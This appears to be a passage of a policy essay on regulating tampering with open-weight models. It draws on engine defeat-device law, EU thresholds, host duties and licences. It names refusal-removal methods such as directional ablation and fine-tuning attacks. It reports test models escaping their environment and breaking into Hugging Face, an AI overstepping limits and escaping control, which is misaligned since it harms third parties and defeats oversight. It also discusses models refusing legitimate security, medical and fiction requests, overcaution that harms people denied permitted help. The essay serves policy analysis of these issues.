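| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | The check comes before the weights are out |
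| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and power to block | The check comes before release, but most measures take 18 months to start |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement suits open weights best, because a mistake can't be corrected later. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a similar approach through the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before deploying them, and the ban on deploying untested models would cover open-source releases, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

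The SAFE AI Act has the strictest standards of the three, and its sponsors describe it as a minimum that states can exceed. It would also include civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The 18-month delay before testing begins is a serious weakness for open models. They trail closed models by less than a year, so a capability that worries Congress now could be downloadable before then.

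The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits an agent that breaks into a company's network on its own much better than it fits criminals who remove a model's refusals and use it to do what they intend. A court would also have to decide whether an altered copy is still the original developer's model.

Ordinary negligence law might fill the gap, but Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent for holding a developer liable when an open model enables a large attack. Europe also has a gap in its liability law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model.

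### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}} .$$

The long fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* shows how far tampering falls below this threshold. The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, and a token takes about the same computing in training as in fine-tuning, so the threshold is about 183 billion tokens, a third of the training total. The attack used 305 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of the threshold, even though its aim was to teach the model a missing subject, which takes far more work than removing refusals.

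Directional ablation removes a model's refusals without any training. For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is 700,000 processor-hours. Even if removing the refusals took ten minutes on one such processor, which is a generous estimate, the modifier would use less than a four-millionth of that threshold.

The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. If the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which would still take more than 900,000 processor-hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

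A compute test makes sense for identifying people who build substantially new models, since new abilities usually take a lot of training. It doesn't work for identifying people who remove safeguards, because removal takes so little compute. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because one low enough to cover ablation would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, making the hospital a provider for a change that may be harmless. The one-third threshold is in guidelines and not in the Act, so the Commission could add a different test without new legislation.

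One alternative is to treat everyone who significantly modifies a model as a developer. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball does this for anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies" a model's weights. The rule would cover someone who removes refusals if "substantially" refers to an edit's effect and not its size. It would also cover the hospital, though the consequences would depend on which duties developers have. If those duties applied only to large companies, the hospital would be exempt, as would nearly all the hobbyists who publish altered models.

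EU product law comes closer to judging a modification by its effect. Under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it can be liable as if they had made it. If no other product-safety threshold applies, a modification is substantial when it makes the product more dangerous and changes its performance or purpose in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee.

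Removing refusals makes a model more dangerous, but any competent developer will have foreseen the removal. A developer that carried out a worst-case test might therefore make it easier for modifiers to argue that their change wasn't substantial. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover the typical uploader.

The law could require anyone who publishes a modified model to name the original, run a standard set of harmful and harmless requests on both versions, and disclose any differences in behaviour. This would cost a business little and wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a modified model. The hospital, for example, would learn if its fine-tuning had accidentally weakened refusals. Dishonest uploaders would ignore the requirement, but a host could repeat the test on popular models.

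### A defeat-device ban for AI

The Clean Air Act bans parts with "a principal effect" of bypassing emission controls if the seller knows or should know that buyers will use them that way. A similar AI law could cover programs that automatically remove a model's refusals, the altered models themselves, or paid services that run those models, though the case for a ban is different for each.

Programs that remove refusals are the closest match to the engine tuner's software, and one such program seems to have almost quadrupled the monthly output of altered models. But the method is public, and a competent programmer can reimplement it. Researchers also use the same arithmetic to remove backdoors. A test based on a program's principal effect could ban a tool made only to remove refusals while still allowing a general research library. But developers of such tools would then have a reason to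 add other functions, and courts would have to decide which effect was the principal one.

An altered model is harder to classify than the program used to alter it. A vehicle defeat device has almost no use except to raise emissions, but most of what an altered chatbot writes may be lawful. A seller can truthfully say that customers use the model for fiction, medicine or security research.

Paid services that run altered models are the most promising target for regulation, since the operator can see who its customers are and what they ask. A regulator could require the operator to check customers who want help with hacking, keep records and refuse the most dangerous requests, without banning the altered model.

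The nearest precedent is an offence in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. UK ministers often bring different parts of an act into force on different dates, so a developer or host would need to check whether the offence is in force. It is too new to show whether such a law reduces the supply of these generators.

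Two features of the offence would transfer well. First, it depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do, so an ordinary image model isn't illegal merely because a criminal could misuse it. Second, the government proposed in November 2025 to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test models, because such testing could otherwise break the law on abuse images.

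The offence works in theory because nobody may lawfully make the images. General refusals cover a much wider range of material. Explaining how malware works, for example, can be a crime or legitimate teaching, depending on who is asking and why. A similar offence could reasonably cover a model that somebody fine-tuned on ransomware and advertised to criminals, but extending it to general models with their refusals removed would criminalise many people who had done no harm.

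### Duties on hosts

MacCarthy argues that a ban on models that fail safety tests could be enforced through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Dangerous models would still exist, but companies and ordinary users would find them as unattractive as other illegal goods online. MacCarthy answers the objection that only outlaws would then have them by pointing out that governments ban guns and pirated films despite the same objection.

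The argument for placing legal duties on hosts is stronger for large models than for small ones. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without renting data-centre machines, so duties on cloud companies could limit its use. Banning sites from hosting a small model that runs at home could make it harder to find, but anyone with a link to a surviving copy could still download it. Cloud companies don't usually know which model a customer is running, and a duty to find out would intrude on customers with confidential data.

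A host shouldn't have to guarantee that none of its millions of files is an altered model. The EU's Digital Services Act has a more workable rule for illegal content, under which a host avoids liability if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. For altered models, a regulator could notify the host of a specific file, and the host would have to remove it along with any exact or compressed copies. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act probably protects hosts from most civil claims over what users upload, though not from federal criminal law, so Congress would have to write this removal duty explicitly.

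The duty also needs a definition of what is illegal. A regulator could start with models that failed a required test and models adapted for a particular serious crime. Without a definition, hosts will remove too many models if they face penalties for leaving a model up but none for taking it down.

### Licences and copyright locks

Until lawmakers act, developers could try to forbid tampering in their licences. A clause against removing safeguards would give hosts a clear reason to take down an altered copy, but would do little against the person who made it. Mishcon de Reya, discussing the copying of models through their outputs, points out that terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. The same problem arises when someone downloads an altered model from a stranger's page. The developer might sue for copyright infringement instead, but whether copyright protects model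 weights is unsettled, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a human author.

A broad anti-tampering clause would also forbid useful research. A developer that wants a clause of this kind should allow private testing and restrict only the publication of copies with weakened safeguards. Many developers will prefer a permissive licence because it attracts users, and a clause that only honest people obey may not be worth losing those users.

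Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits supplying tools for doing so. An ordinary open-weight file has no such measure, so editing it breaks neither rule. The law could apply to encrypted weights that run only on trusted hardware, if copyright protects them.

Since 2015, an exemption from the circumvention ban has let vehicle owners get past the locks on a vehicle's software for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification. The 2024 renewal runs until October 2027. The exemption is no defence against other laws, including EPA's rules, so an owner may unlock the software but may not then disable the emission controls. It also doesn't generally legalise selling tools for getting past the locks.

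This is a good model for AI because it separates access from harm. One law could protect people's right to inspect and edit a model they run, while another punishes particular uses or forms of distribution. But copyright exemptions can't remove every barrier to inspecting models. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and harmful output in generative AI, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from account rules and similar restrictions, which the circumvention ban doesn't govern.

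### Lawful reasons to remove refusals

Security work is the strongest case for altered models. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial AI vendors regularly refuse to help with authorised attacks on a client's systems, attempts to reproduce a known exploit, and analysis of attackers' tools, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. In its view, running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

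An incident in July 2026 gave the argument some support. Models that OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Williamson, writing for the policy think tank CEPA, recounts that the defenders first tried commercial models, but the models' guardrails blocked them. They then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines to investigate the attack. Williamson concludes that lawmakers should assume attackers will get capable models and make sure defenders have them too.

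The case supports access to permissive models more than altering them. GLM-5.2 had refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's hacking test, so the defenders probably didn't need to remove any safeguards. Commercial vendors could also have solved the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service. Mishcon de Reya itself prefers tiered access with accountability to a choice between unrestricted local models and a closed service whose owner can reduce its abilities without notice. But a defender under attack can't wait a week for a vendor's approval, and somebody with secret or legally privileged files may not be allowed to send them to a vendor.

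Researchers need altered models as well. They remove refusals to find out how safeguards work, to measure what a model could help a malicious user do, and to test new defences. A broad ban would forbid the kind of work that produced most of the evidence about tamper resistance.

Other users alter a model because it refuses too much. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a murder scene can fairly complain when a model refuses to help. Developers could reduce the demand for altered models by making models that refuse fewer legitimate requests.

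Free-speech law limits how far a US ban could go. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted films, because the law targeted what the program does. A carefully written ban on distributing programs that remove safety controls might survive on the same reasoning, but a ban on publishing the underlying research would be much harder to defend. Courts haven't settled whether model weights, which people don't read as text, count as speech.

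### Trying out the repair exceptions

The engine tampering ban has exceptions for repairs, temporary emergencies and companies that get a modified engine recertified. The same exceptions in a ban on removing a model's refusals would cover some lawful uses but not others.

| Reason for modifying | Repair, with the control restored | Temporary emergency | Recertification under the modifier's name |
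|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised security work | Only if deleting the altered copy counts as restoring it | Yes, during an attack | Yes, for firms that offer it as a service |
| Research on safeguards | Only if deletion counts | No | Poor fit, since researchers may publish no model |
| Excessive refusals | Yes, if dangerous requests still meet a refusal | No | Yes, for a published version |
| Private preference | No | No | Too costly for one person |

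The repair exception works well for excessive refusals. A modifier could show that the new version answers more harmless questions and still refuses as many dangerous ones as the original. Both figures are easy to measure, though the law would have to specify the test questions and who or what judges the answers.

Defenders need a suitable model ready before an attack, because a team that starts looking for one during the attack loses time. This weakens the case for an emergency exception, which the Hugging Face incident makes seem attractive. A rule that allowed altered models only after an attack had begun would mainly help defenders who had already broken it by preparing one in advance.

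Recertification would suit a company that sells an altered model, which could take on the developer's duties and test what it sells. The law would need a further exception for researchers, perhaps like the UK's proposal for authorised testers. A requirement for prior approval would exclude students and independent researchers, who have found many of the weaknesses in current defences. An exception for good-faith research with secure storage would be easier to use but would cause more disputes over who qualifies.

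These difficulties suggest that the ban is too broad. Engine law restricts private owners because every tampered truck pollutes other people's air, but somebody who alters a model at home and asks it about medieval poisons harms nobody. A law that left private modification alone, regulated publication and commercial services, and punished crimes would need far fewer exceptions.

### Where the engine comparison fails

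Engine penalties are set per defeat device. An ordinary seller faced up to $5,911 for each one in 2025, so the maximum rose with the number sold. If AI law charged that amount for each altered model, someone who published one model for anyone to download would owe $5,911. If it charged for each download, a hobbyist whose model had 15,461 downloads, the average Lin and colleagues found, would owe about $91 million. Because copying is free, the number of copies is a poor guide to either guilt or harm. Penalties would have to depend on how dangerous the model was, what the publisher knew and how much money they made.

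Inspection also fails, because although a state can inspect a truck, nobody can routinely inspect the models on private computers, and few people would want a government that could. This rules out most enforcement against owners, but it doesn't affect a duty to test before release. It affects enforcement against hosts and paid services only slightly, because anyone who visits or pays can see their products.

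Legal duties are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Officials can check an imported truck's engine certificate at the port, but model weights arrive over the internet, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy would require every model to comply with US safety rules to gain access to the US market, which would also give Washington something to offer in talks with Beijing. Amodei objects that barring US businesses from using open models does nothing about misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

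Both arguments can be right, because a market rule won't stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model but may persuade a Chinese developer that wants American customers to test the model first. The rule would have less influence over developers that release weights for free and earn little from American users. An agreement with China would reach those developers too, but it would be unwise to depend on one, even though Amodei and MacCarthy both think cooperation on a narrow danger such as biological weapons is possible.

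EPA can also define a clean engine exactly, in grams of nitrogen oxides per unit of work. AI law has no comparable unit. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion describes a disaster, which a tester can't cause just to measure it. Harm scores are measurable, but they depend on the choice of judge. Regulators could still set limits for particular dangers. For example, they could test whether novices complete the steps of a biological task more often with a model whose refusals have been removed than without it. They would have to choose a separate test for each danger and revise it as models improve, and developers would need to know the pass mark before training a model.
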